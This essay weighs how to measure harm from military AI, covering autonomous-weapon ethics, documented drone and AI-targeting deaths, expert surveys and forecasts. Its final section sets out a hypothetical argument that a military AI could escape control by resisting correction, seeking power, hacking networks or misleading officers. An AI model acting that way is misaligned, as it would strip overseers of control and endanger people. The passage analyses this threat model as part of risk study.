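In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied how wars grow, using yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. They treated each year's deaths as the previous year's multiplied by an escalation factor, so a factor of 2 means deaths doubled. They found that wars mostly become large by escalating, rather than by starting large or lasting long. Very large civil wars tend to subside, whereas large wars between states seem about as likely to grow further as to shrink.

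This gives some support to the idea that small and large wars between states are the same sort of event, escalated to different degrees. The support is limited because the data included only 22 such wars. Clauset and colleagues had to borrow escalation factors from civil wars and adjust the model, and more than one adjusted version reproduced the historical record. The finding also covers only wars that are already under way, so it doesn't show whether one mistaken strike belongs to the same process.

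The curve is also unreliable for wars far larger than those in the data. According to Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset considered how long the world might wait for a war with a billion battle deaths if the process that produces wars stayed the same. Extending his fitted curve gives very roughly 1,400 years, but that war would be sixty times as large as any in the data. The formula has no upper limit, so it also gives a waiting time for a war that kills 80 billion people, ten times the world's population.

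None of this is a reason to reject deaths as a measure, but the fact that the levels form one line in the statistics does not show that they form one process.

### Two strikes that each kill one soldier

Suppose a soldier who is a lawful target is walking alone down a road. In one case, a drone crew watches him for a minute and decides to fire. In another, an autonomous weapon matches his heat and outline to a target profile and fires. In both cases he dies at the same moment from the same warhead. Each strike has a death toll of one and a magnitude of zero, yet many critics of autonomous weapons think the autonomous strike involves a further wrong.

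This is the dignity objection, which, as Taddeo and Blanchard explain, concerns the process that leads to a killing. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) gives two grounds for it. A machine cannot understand or respect the value of a life because it isn't alive, and an algorithm that reduces people to data points treats them as things. Laid out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

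1. Every person has inherent worth, which limits how others may kill him as well as when.
2. A killing respects that worth only if whoever decides on it can understand what a life is worth.
3. A machine can't understand this, however accurate it is.
4. When an autonomous weapon selects a person and fires, the machine makes the decision.
5. The killing therefore violates the person's dignity, even if a human soldier could lawfully have killed him.

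The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, disputes the fourth step, arguing that the person who programs the weapon to attack enemy soldiers has already decided that enemy soldiers will die, and the weapon only selects which one. A mortar shell does much the same, since often nobody can say why it killed one man and spared the man beside him. This seems right for a weapon that is active for a minute over a known trench. It is less convincing for one that searches a district all afternoon, because the person who programmed it, unlike a mortar crew, doesn't know where or when it will strike.

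Leveringhaus disputes the second step by citing NATO's bombing during the Kosovo war. The pilots released their bombs on given coordinates from 15,000 feet and never saw the people below. He doubts that they were thinking mainly about the value of human life. If a killing is permissible only when the killer appreciates that value, a lot of the killing in ordinary modern warfare is impermissible too. He concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would be an argument for pacifism, or none of them do.

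The disagreement seems to be mainly about the second step. Some philosophers hold that what makes a killing in war permissible is a fact about the target, such as his responsibility for a threat, so the state of mind of whoever fires doesn't matter. Others hold that it depends on the killer's intentions, and a machine has none. The first step is easier to accept. Leveringhaus notes that international law bans blinding lasers, which suggests that even soldiers, whom the enemy is allowed to kill, have some claim about how it happens.

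The accountability objection concerns what happens after the death. Human Rights Watch argues that prosecutors would struggle to hold an operator criminally liable for the unpredictable act of a system the operator can't understand, and that civil claims against programmers also face obstacles. Leveringhaus replies that those who deploy such a weapon know it may do something unforeseen and accept that risk on other people's behalf, so it is odd to call them blameless. States can also pay for harm that no commander ordered. The United States compensated Afghan families after one of its soldiers, Robert Bales, left his base without authorisation and went on a shooting rampage. These are fair answers to the claim that nobody could be responsible, but whether anyone is held accountable for a particular death varies from case to case, and the death count is the same either way.

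Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that lives matter more than any of this. If human crews would kill 100 people in a campaign and autonomous weapons would achieve the same result while killing 60, using the autonomous weapons would spare 40 people. Those 40 have dignity too, and if human crews killed them, it would be strange to tell their families that they died so that a person rather than a machine could do the killing.

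The strength of this reply depends on how much weight a critic gives to the extra wrong of being killed by a machine. If it has no weight, the machines' 60 deaths are less bad than the crews' 100, and deaths are the right measure. If a killing by machine is worse by some fixed factor, the two campaigns are equally bad when that factor is 100/60, or about 1.67. A critic should choose the machines if the factor is lower, say 1.2, and the crews if it is higher, say 2. Either way the critic is still using a single scale, but it now measures deaths weighted by what caused them.

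Leveringhaus is in this middle group. His own objection to autonomous weapons is that a soldier can hold his fire out of pity, whereas a weapon that has picked its target will go through with the attack. He regards this as a loss, but thinks saving enough lives could justify it. He adds that dignity, as many non-consequentialist philosophers understand it, allows no such trade. On that view, no factor is high enough, so the two wrongs can't share a ratio scale.

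The absolute position is hard to maintain when the number of deaths is large. If using machines reduced the deaths from a million to a thousand, few people would insist on human crews. But anyone who would accept the machines in that case has accepted that the extra wrong has a finite weight, and needs to give at least a rough estimate of it.

A count of deaths also doesn't measure harms that kill nobody. Zero has no logarithm, so a harm without deaths has no magnitude on Richardson's scale. Armed drones could fly over a town for a year, with parents keeping their children indoors, and the death toll would be zero if no drone fired.

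### Peace, a war that kills 99%, and a war that kills everyone

The best-known test of deaths as a measure at the severe end of the scale comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and he asks which of the two differences is greater.

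Measured by deaths, the step from peace to a war that kills 99% of people is 99 times as large as the step from that war to extinction. With a population of eight billion, the first step adds 7.92 billion deaths and the second adds 80 million. On Richardson's scale, the 99% war and a war that causes extinction are practically the same event, because their magnitudes differ by about 0.004 and the usual uncertainty is half a unit of magnitude in either direction.

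Parfit thought most people would agree that the step from peace to the 99% war is the larger, but he believed that the step from that war to extinction is much larger. He pointed out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Nearly all of human history may therefore still lie ahead if some people survive, and extinction would prevent it. His argument rests partly on the happiness of future people, but someone who cares more about science, art or progress towards a just society has a similar reason, since these would end as well.

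Those who disagree mostly deny that people who will never exist can lose anything. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that making people happy is morally good, but creating more happy people is morally neutral. If an outcome can be worse only when it is worse for someone, the only harm in the last step is the deaths of the remaining 80 million people, and the 99-to-1 ratio still holds.

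A strict version of this view conflicts with the common belief that if a child would live only in agony, that is a reason not to conceive it, even though this child doesn't exist yet either. Anyone who counts possible suffering needs to explain why possible happiness counts for nothing. Parfit's side has a similar problem, because if every life that never begins is a loss, a couple who decide against having children have done something that belongs on the same scale as a killing, and hardly anyone believes that.

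Plenty of people will want to give future lives some weight but less than a death, and then the answer depends on numbers nobody has. Assume that the survivors of the 99% war would recover and have 100 billion descendants over the following millennia, and that each life that never happens counts as some fraction w of a death. In billions, the last step is larger if

0.08 + 100w > 7.92

which means that w must be above about 0.078. A person who counts a missing future life at a tenth of a death agrees with Parfit, and one who counts it at a twentieth does not. With a trillion descendants, the dividing line drops to less than a hundredth. If the survivors probably wouldn't recover, it rises again, because the 99% war would already have cost most of that future.

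This affects practical choices even though everyone agrees that extinction is the worst of the three outcomes. If one policy lowered the chance of the 99% war by one percentage point and another lowered the chance of extinction by half a point, the first could be expected to save about 79 million people now alive and the second about 40 million. The first policy is therefore better by a count of deaths, but the second is very probably better on Parfit's view.

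By deaths, a permanent worldwide tyranny could also rank below a war from which humanity recovers, though plenty of people would think it worse.

### Comparing harms that have no common unit

Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no single unit measures both. People may still be able to compare them. A woman can be sure that her oldest friendship matters more than a free lunch without believing that it is worth some particular number of lunches. In the same way, a person can judge a nuclear war to be worse than one undignified killing without knowing how many such killings would equal it.

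The hard cases are those where neither harm is clearly worse. Someone may compare the campaign in which human crews kill 100 people with the one in which machines kill 60, and be unable to say which is worse. If she found them equally bad, cutting the machines' toll to 59 should lead her to judge the human crews' campaign worse. Most likely she would be just as unsure as before, which suggests that the two campaigns weren't exactly equal for her and that no precise exchange rate between deaths and dignity describes what she thinks. She may have an exchange rate without knowing it, but it is at least as plausible that she doesn't have one.

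Deaths work well as a measure over a wide middle range. A war that kills ten million people kills a thousand times as many as one that kills ten thousand, so a factor of 1.67 for the manner of killing could not reverse their order. Both wars also leave most of humanity alive, so the question of future generations hardly arises. Even in this range, death tolls are better for ranking wars than for measuring how much harm they do. Clauset and colleagues say that one war with 500,000 deaths is arguably worse than a number of smaller ones, because its indirect effects on politics and economies reach further. If they are right, a hundred wars of 5,000 deaths each would do less harm than that one war, even though the total number of deaths is the same.

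Some comparisons need no exchange rate, because one harm is worse in every respect that anyone has proposed. The swarm case, for example, is worse than the drone case because it kills thousands of people instead of one, the attackers intend it, and it would terrify a whole city. The false-warning case is harder to compare with the swarm. It kills several thousand times as many people and might put later generations at risk, but its leaders believe they are under attack, while those who release the swarm mean to murder civilians. Nearly everyone would still call the nuclear war worse, but this requires a judgement that tens of millions of deaths outweigh the difference in intention, which the death toll alone can't establish.

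## What is documented about humanitarian harm now

Humanitarian harm is the best-documented level in any of the classifications, because people have already died in attacks that critics blame on military AI. For several recent wars there are dates, places and death tolls. It is much harder to find out who or what chose each target, and whether any of the victims would have lived without the software.

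### Libya, 2020

Several publications have suggested that a battle in Libya was the first in which an autonomous weapon hunted people. The claim comes from a few sentences in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored an arms embargo. In March 2020 the government in Tripoli began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel wrote that as his troops and supply convoys retreated, remotely piloted aircraft "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 hunted them down. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that dives onto its target and explodes. The panel said the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

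This does not show that a machine chose to attack anyone. Because the panel wrote "or", it is unclear which weapons did the hunting. A drone that can attack without a data link may still have had one that day, with a person picking the target. The panel mentions "significant casualties" but gives no number of deaths from the Kargu-2. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study for law students, reprints an article from The Verge that applies the phrase to Haftar's troops. In the panel's text, though, the phrase follows a mention of Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to refer to them.

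The panel listed Turkey as responsible for bringing the drone into Libya in breach of the embargo, and Turkish officials rejected its account. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that the armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order, although he accepted that the capability was technically possible, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. The manufacturer, STM, also denied that the drone had attacked autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Anonymous military sources in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) confirmed that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya several times and had steered themselves to the target area, but said that operators on the ground decided on each strike.

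All these people had reasons to deny it, and STM's marketing had promised on-board machine learning that could respond to targets such as a vehicle or a person. Outside specialists disagree. In the article that Rešlová reprints, the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn reads the panel as heavily implying that machine learning picked targets. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, thinks the drone could have worked that way but that nobody knows whether it did. Artillery was firing in the same battle, which makes it harder to tell which weapon caused which casualty. Kallenborn adds that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or its software is in charge. If he is right, the only way to find out is from the operators or their logs.

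Haftar's men were also fighters, and the laws of war usually allow attacks on fighters even as they retreat. Proof that an autonomous weapon attacked them would therefore not by itself show harm to civilians or a breach of those laws.

### Drones in Ukraine and Sudan

The UN's human rights monitoring mission in Ukraine records civilian casualties by weapon. Short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 and April 2025, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). *Civilian casualties in Ukraine rose by 49% in March compared with February* (2026) reports that the mission's count of deaths from these drones rose from 226 in 2024 to 580 in 2025. In the first half of 2026 they killed 418 people, about 30% of civilian deaths in the war in that period, according to UN data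 in Dengi.ua's *Drone and Missile Attacks* (2026). Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) reports that they killed another 111 and wounded 710 in July, the worst month yet for this weapon.

These are minimum figures, and later updates can raise them. UN Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) gives the mission's first total for May 2026 as 274 civilians killed by all weapons. By July that total had risen to 282, according to UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026).

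A typical short-range drone sends live video to a pilot, who steers it into the target. Danielle Bell, the head of the mission, said that half of the civilians killed near the front in March 2026 were older people. Drones attacked some of them on their way to collect their pensions or while they were working in their gardens. Residents describe the drones as hunting them, though in most cases a pilot was presumably steering the drone. Russia denies that it targets civilians.

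AI plays a part in some of these attacks. According to Mother Jones (2026), many drones in the war have software that takes control for the last 500 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 18 seconds. The pilot has normally picked the target by then, but if jamming has cut the link and a child then runs up to the target, the pilot can't call off the attack.

Whether this software leads to more or fewer civilian deaths depends on what the pilots aim at. A drone that loses its link will probably crash or miss unless it has the software. By making drones more likely to hit their targets, the software reduces the chance that one aimed at a tank comes down on a house, but it also makes an attack on a bus more likely to succeed. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't disrupt, so some of the same attacks would have succeeded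 without any AI.

News reports disagree about whether any drones in Ukraine choose their own targets. *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, an NPR report carried by WGCU, describes the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control. *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, says Russia has "reportedly" used fully autonomous drones "to deadly effect", but it names no attack, and the claim is hard to check without a date, a place or a recovered drone.

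In Sudan, where the army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023, drones have become the leading cause of civilian deaths. They killed at least 880 civilians between January and April 2026, according to the UN Human Rights Office's *Türk issues high alert on widening Sudan conflict*. By the end of October the office had confirmed over 2,230 civilian deaths for the year and attributed over 1,630 of them to drones, according to its announcement in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). In the first half of the year it documented at least 39 drone strikes on markets and 16 on health facilities. On 20 March, air and drone strikes on a teaching hospital in El Daein killed at least 64 people, including 13 children, according to UN Sudan.

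The Sudanese totals sort deaths by weapon but do not separate piloted drones from those without a pilot. Mother Jones, citing the UN, reports that semi-autonomous drones carried out some of the strikes, but it gives no number. "Semi-autonomous" could describe anything from an autopilot that holds a drone's altitude to software that follows a moving truck. Neither side would have needed AI to hit a market, because a market does not move and a drone can use satellite navigation to reach fixed coordinates.

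### Target lists in Gaza

In Gaza, the dispute is over Lavender and Gospel, the Israeli software that proposes people and buildings to attack. The only broad figure for the scale of Israel's AI targeting comes from Mother Jones, which reports that the Israeli military detected hundreds of thousands of targets with AI between 7 October 2023 and the end of 2025, but doesn't say who counted them. An army doesn't attack every target it detects, so this figure can't be converted into a number of strikes, let alone deaths.

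The most detailed claims come from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the Israeli magazine +972 for an April 2024 article. They said that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that about one in ten of its identifications was wrong. By their account, an officer often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that it belonged to a man. They also said that in the first weeks of the war, commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

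The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine that intelligence independently. The two accounts differ on how much the analysts actually examined, but in both the software exists and a person formally approved each target.

Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 deaths by the end of 2025. Its figures include both fighters and civilians, and don't record how the Israeli military chose each target. The testimony is reasonable evidence that software helped select people whom the army then killed, but neither it nor the ministry's figures are enough to work out how many.

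### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Early UN and Iranian counts found at least 168 dead, according to Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission later counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). American officials spoke of 123 dead children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. That figure excludes adults, so it can be consistent with the mission's total.

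The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the strike. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from officials who described its findings to Bloomberg, and other outlets then summarised Bloomberg's article. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), the school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images taken over almost a decade showed new walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. An analyst noticed some of these changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

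American planners were using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps people find and rank targets. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site. Officials said that some staff at Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming assault, which left less time to check targets. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

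Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said people keep the final say over what to attack and when. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision at Minab, and Livingstone cites former officials who also blame people more than AI. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, but that finding doesn't establish how much the software contributed to the attack.

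These accounts include a report, absent from the other cases, that the military's own investigators named reliance on AI as one cause of the deaths. Publication of the inquiry could confirm or weaken that report. None of the accounts shows that software decided by itself to attack a school.

### From a death to its cause

The table sets out how far the evidence goes in each case.

| Case | Who or what selected the target | Documented harm | Military's answer | Evidence that AI contributed |
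|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Disputed: an operator or the Kargu-2 | No death toll for the Kargu-2 | Turkey: operators decided | Weak |
| Ukraine, January 2025 to July 2026 | Mostly remote pilots | 1,109 civilians killed by short-range drones (UN) | Russia: it does not target civilians | Good for guidance in some attacks; number unknown |
| Sudan, January to October 2026 | Not established | Over 1,630 civilians killed by drones (UN) | None reported on AI | Very weak |
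| Gaza, from October 2023 | Software proposed, officers approved | No toll for targets that software proposed | Israel: analysts decide, and Lavender is a database | Reasonable for its use; number unknown |
| Minab, February 2026 | A database entry, Maven's recommendation and human approval | 157 people killed (UN) | US: humans decide; inquiry unpublished | Fairly good, though second-hand; share unknown |

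Ukraine and Sudan account for about 95% of the deaths counted in the table. In Ukraine people steered most of the drones, and nobody has shown that Sudan is different, so the total can't be treated as a count of deaths caused by AI. Some of the attacks did use AI, and it may have contributed to deaths in a few of them, but the total can't be used to identify which ones.

The UN's totals also don't include the number of drone flights. Civilian deaths from short-range drones in Ukraine rose by more than 150% between 2024 and 2025. Each flight became less deadly on average if the armies flew three times as many drones, but much more deadly if they flew the same number. Linking the rise to better software would require knowing how many drones flew and which of them had the software.

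Even where software clearly helped to choose a target, people set the rules for its use. Suppose the officers who described Lavender were right about both the error rate and the permitted civilian toll, and that the army attacked 100 people on the list as junior militants. About ten of them would have been listed by mistake, and the rule would have allowed 1,500 to 2,000 other people to die in the same attacks. The actual toll would probably have been far lower, because the rule set only a maximum. But perfect software would have removed only the ten mistakes and left the rule in place.

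The software still contributed to the harm, because a rule that permits a given number of deaths per name permits more deaths when there are more names. If analysts working by hand could have produced 50 names in the time it took Lavender to produce 1,000, the same rule would have permitted one-twentieth as many deaths. The death toll is the number of names attacked multiplied by the average number of people killed for each, so it can't be divided into deaths caused by the software and deaths caused by the rule.

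The officials' account of Minab has the same structure. The children might have lived if someone had updated the database, if planners had had another week, if the civilian-protection staff had kept their jobs, or if Maven had flagged the playground. Each failure may have been necessary for the disaster, so it makes little sense to divide the blame among them by percentage. A government choosing what to fix can reasonably ask which failure is easiest to prevent, but the answer doesn't establish which one caused the deaths.

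To say how many people AI killed, an investigator would have to subtract the number who would have died without it:

deaths caused by the system = deaths with the system − deaths without it

Only the first number on the right is ever recorded. At Minab, the second could be anything from zero to 157. A slower campaign might never have reached the site, or might have given an analyst time to look at a recent photograph. But the database would still have listed the school as a military base, and planners without AI have made similar mistakes. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after planners picked the wrong building and checked it against databases that still listed the embassy at its old address.

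The net number of deaths from a military AI system can also be negative, if the system prevented more than it caused. But when a commander cancels an attack because of the software, there is no damage to record and probably no press report. People who think military AI has benefits can therefore fairly complain that counts of the dead tend to show its harm and miss any benefit.

### Whether AI could spare civilians

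Supporters of military AI argue that it could make war less deadly for civilians. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a paper by a Harvard study group, calls it plausible that better image recognition will reduce mistaken identification and accidental harm. It describes systems that look for civilians passing through an area, recognise the symbols on humanitarian sites, and pause an attack when they detect a risk. The argument rests on what the technology could do and includes no figures for lives saved.

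The argument for weapons that choose their own targets is at least a decade old. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, discussed it in a 2013 report that Rešlová excerpts. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", software that would keep a robot within the laws of war. Defenders of such weapons said they need not be perfect, only better than the people they replace, who do not always behave well in war. Heyns pointed out that if robots could follow the law better than people, armies might have a duty to use them. The American strike on the aid worker's car in Kabul was the sort of mistake these defenders hope to prevent.

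The Minab strike gives some support to the argument that AI can protect civilians. A program that compared the database entry with recent satellite images might well have detected a playground inside the supposed military base. Since the strike, Palantir has built tools to review old intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people missed, according to Hindustan Times. If the tools work, they will make some schools safer, but the only evidence so far that they work is an anonymous source's description of their purpose.

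Critics reply that recognising a building is much easier than understanding a person. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine could miss the subtle signs that show whether someone is dangerous, and could misread the fear of a person facing it as a threat. These are also predictions. Kallenborn, who warns that image recognition might mistake a child for a soldier, says it is an open question how often such errors happen in real use.

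Published test results are scarce and not encouraging. Livingstone puts Maven's rate of correct identification at roughly 60%. Bloomberg reported the same figure in 2024 for an American army corps, whose human analysts got about 84% right. Image recognition has improved much since then, so the comparison is a poor guide to current software. It also measures how well people and software recognise military equipment, which is only part of avoiding civilians, since an analyst can identify a tank correctly and still overlook civilians sheltering behind it.

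A lower error rate would not guarantee fewer deaths. Suppose an air force using human analysts makes 200 strikes in a month and hits civilians by mistake in 5% of them, or ten strikes. New software halves the error rate to 2.5%, but finds targets so quickly that the air force makes 1,000 strikes in a month, 25 of which hit civilians. The manufacturer could truthfully say that its software halved the error rate, even though the number of mistaken strikes rose from ten to 25. The extra strikes might save lives in some wars by ending them sooner, but this would have to be shown for each particular war. The pace of strikes on the first day in Iran shows why the number of strikes has to be considered along with the error rate.

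One useful test would be to give human analysts and software the same past targets, including some that turned out to be schools or homes, and compare how many each rejected. Comparing similar units with and without the system would show whether it led to more strikes. Armed forces hold the records for both tests but have obvious reasons to keep them secret.

For now, the deaths and events are fairly well documented, though the known toll is a minimum, but the evidence of what AI contributed to them is weak. A classification that calls humanitarian harm "present" is right that people are dying, but the label doesn't mean that autonomy has been proved to be the cause. Apart from landmines, the most detailed allegation that a weapon selected human targets by itself is still the one from Libya, and the panel attributed no civilian deaths to that weapon.

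## What supports the claims about catastrophic and existential harm

No military AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so people who make claims about this level of harm rely on surveys of specialists, forecasts and theoretical arguments instead of death counts. The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weakly reassuring, because a system with a 1% chance each year of starting one would still have a 95% chance of getting through its first five years without one.

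### A survey of specialists

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause each of five levels of harm between 2025 and 2030, assuming that governments and organisations took no new measures. For each risk, experts spread 100 points over the five levels. An expert who thought a catastrophe had a one in ten chance would put ten points on the top level.

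The table gives the definitions for two of the scale's ten kinds of harm and shows the level where each of the three recurring cases would fall.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Recurring case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Drone |
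| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Swarm |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | False warning |

The survey was a Delphi study, in which participants see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds in autumn 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. Revising can clear up misunderstandings, but it also means the final answers are not independent.

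One of the 24 risks covers cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm. On average, experts gave it a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 28%. Their average estimate was 12% if governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective precautions. About 27% of the panel named this risk among their top three concerns, more than named any other.

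The 21% applies to a category that includes criminals who write malware and terrorists who design a virus, as well as armies that use autonomous weapons, so it is not the chance that military AI will kill a million people. The category covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, so a software error like the one in the false-warning case would probably belong under a different risk.

A catastrophe on this scale does not require any deaths. MIT FutureTech told experts to go by the highest level that any kind of harm reached, so a loss of $100 billion was enough. One participant argued that AI-assisted cyberattacks already do far more than $20 billion of damage a year, which comes to more than $100 billion over five years. If that is right, a catastrophe is almost certain even if nobody dies. The top level also covers both a million deaths and human extinction, so the survey gives no separate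 probability for extinction.

The choice of experts may also have raised the figure. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 84 people rated this one, and people who choose to work on a danger probably take it more seriously than their colleagues. All 24 risks received more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, including offensive content and software that works less well for some groups of people, and 18 received more than 10%. If the risks were independent, there would be at least an 89% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030. The research team warns that the risks are probably linked and that nobody estimated a combined probability. Still, such high figures for such different dangers suggest that some experts were thinking mainly of financial losses, or put a few points on the top severity level whatever the risk.

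The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament produced much lower estimates for AI, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but it set the threshold at about 800 million deaths. If disasters become rarer with size at the rate Clauset found for wars, disasters 800 times as deadly would be about 35 times as rare, and 21% would become 0.6%. This extrapolates far beyond Clauset's data, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from the definitions.

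The survey's average severity scores are harder to use. The calculation, given in MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, numbers the levels from 1 to 5 and averages them. Suppose one risk is certain to do substantial harm, while another has an even chance of doing negligible or catastrophic harm. Both score 3, but if the catastrophe consists of deaths, the first risk kills at most 99 people and the second can be expected to kill at least 500,000.

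The survey is decent evidence that many people who study these dangers take them seriously and think precautions would help. Its probability estimates are a poor guide to how often such catastrophes would happen, because nobody can yet check whether events these experts give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

### What forecasts can and can't settle

Questions on forecasting sites have a deadline and a rule for settling them, so a forecaster can be proved wrong. *What happens when war gets automated?*, a 2026 retrospective by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, cites two such questions from Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions.

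Forecasters on Metaculus estimated the chance that someone would carry out an assassination with an autonomous weapon by 2025. In December 2024, the question, *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?*, showed a forecast of 38% from 124 people and had closed but not yet resolved. Founders Pledge writes that it resolved "no" in January 2025, and is the only source here for that result.

A single "no" is weak evidence about who forecasts well. If a sceptic had said 5% when the crowd said 38%, the sceptic would have given "no" a 95% chance and the crowd 62%, so the result would favour the sceptic by about 1.5 to 1. A reader who had trusted them equally should then be about 61% confident that the sceptic has the better model. If ten similar but independent questions all ended in "no", the ratio would be about 70 to 1.

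Metaculus has resolved other questions about AI and weapons, but they are too different to form a track record. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether such a disaster would be blamed on an AI cyberattack before 2025. The forecast was about 1%, and no such disaster happened. *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge* (Anthony, 2018) asked about promises not to build autonomous weapons. The crowd expected 6.23 companies to make one, and only two did. The crowd overestimated companies' restraint, but that doesn't show whether it is too optimistic about assassinations.

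A forecasting question can also resolve "no" when the event happened in secret. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone*, which asks about lethal attacks on people, depends on an authorized statement. If the military used such a drone and did not acknowledge it, a forecaster who had correctly predicted the attack would lose points. Even when an attack is public, it can be hard to establish what happened, as in the dispute over Libya.

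The other forecast that Founders Pledge cites is a 75% chance that "slaughterbots", small autonomous weapons that hunt people, will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. The wording on Metaculus is "at least 50". The Metaculus forecast was 68% in December 2024, from 53 forecasters, and 80% in October 2025, from 59. The later figure comes from a panel beside *Will the United States sign a Treaty* (2021), a Metaculus question about a ban on autonomous weapons. The 75% is consistent with these figures, though the number of forecasters is small.

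Even if the forecast is right, it provides little evidence about catastrophe. Fifty deaths fall within the "substantial" level of the MIT FutureTech scale, and a million deaths are 20,000 times as many. If a gang killed 50 people with drones, that would show that the technology works and that someone is willing to use it, but not that anyone could repeat the attack 20,000 times before governments reacted.

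The wording of forecasting questions also makes their results hard to interpret. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will a G-20 country field fully-autonomous* (2025), a question about lethal weapons that leave no decision to a human, had a median answer of May 2031 from 17 forecasters. Under the ICRC's broad definition, G20 countries have had autonomous weapons for decades, so the forecasters must have had something narrower in mind. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* stood at 75% in January 2025, but it counts either 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, so a software failure that did that much damage would count even if nobody was hurt.

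Scoring forecasts against outcomes cannot work for extinction. If it happened, nobody would be left to settle the question as "yes", so a forecaster who gave it a very low probability could never lose points for it.

### The argument that AI with military power could escape control

The claim that military AI could end humanity's control over its future rests mainly on theory. Its supporters give different versions of the argument, but it goes roughly like this:

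1. Armed forces will use AI systems that pursue goals over long periods and make their own plans.
2. Some of these systems will control weapons, or will be able to gain control of them.
3. At least one will pursue a goal that its makers did not intend.
4. It will resist correction and seek more power, because these help with almost any goal.
5. People and their other machines will fail to stop it.
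6. The result will be extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

Competition is the main reason to expect armed forces to use long-term planners, since a headquarters whose software plans faster may win. But commanders want weapons that follow orders, and a system that makes its own plans is hard to trust. Present weapons also aren't long-term planners. A drone that mistakes a pickup for a military vehicle can kill a farmer, but it doesn't plan days ahead. Software that helps run a whole campaign could more plausibly be a long-term planner.

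Governments also have strong reasons to keep such a planner away from their most dangerous weapons. Founders Pledge notes that the American and Chinese presidents publicly resolved to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, and that the United States then put this into law. But these commitments don't cover other weapons, and a capable system might get around them by hacking a network or misleading an officer. How easily it could do so depends on the network and the officer, and outsiders know little about either.

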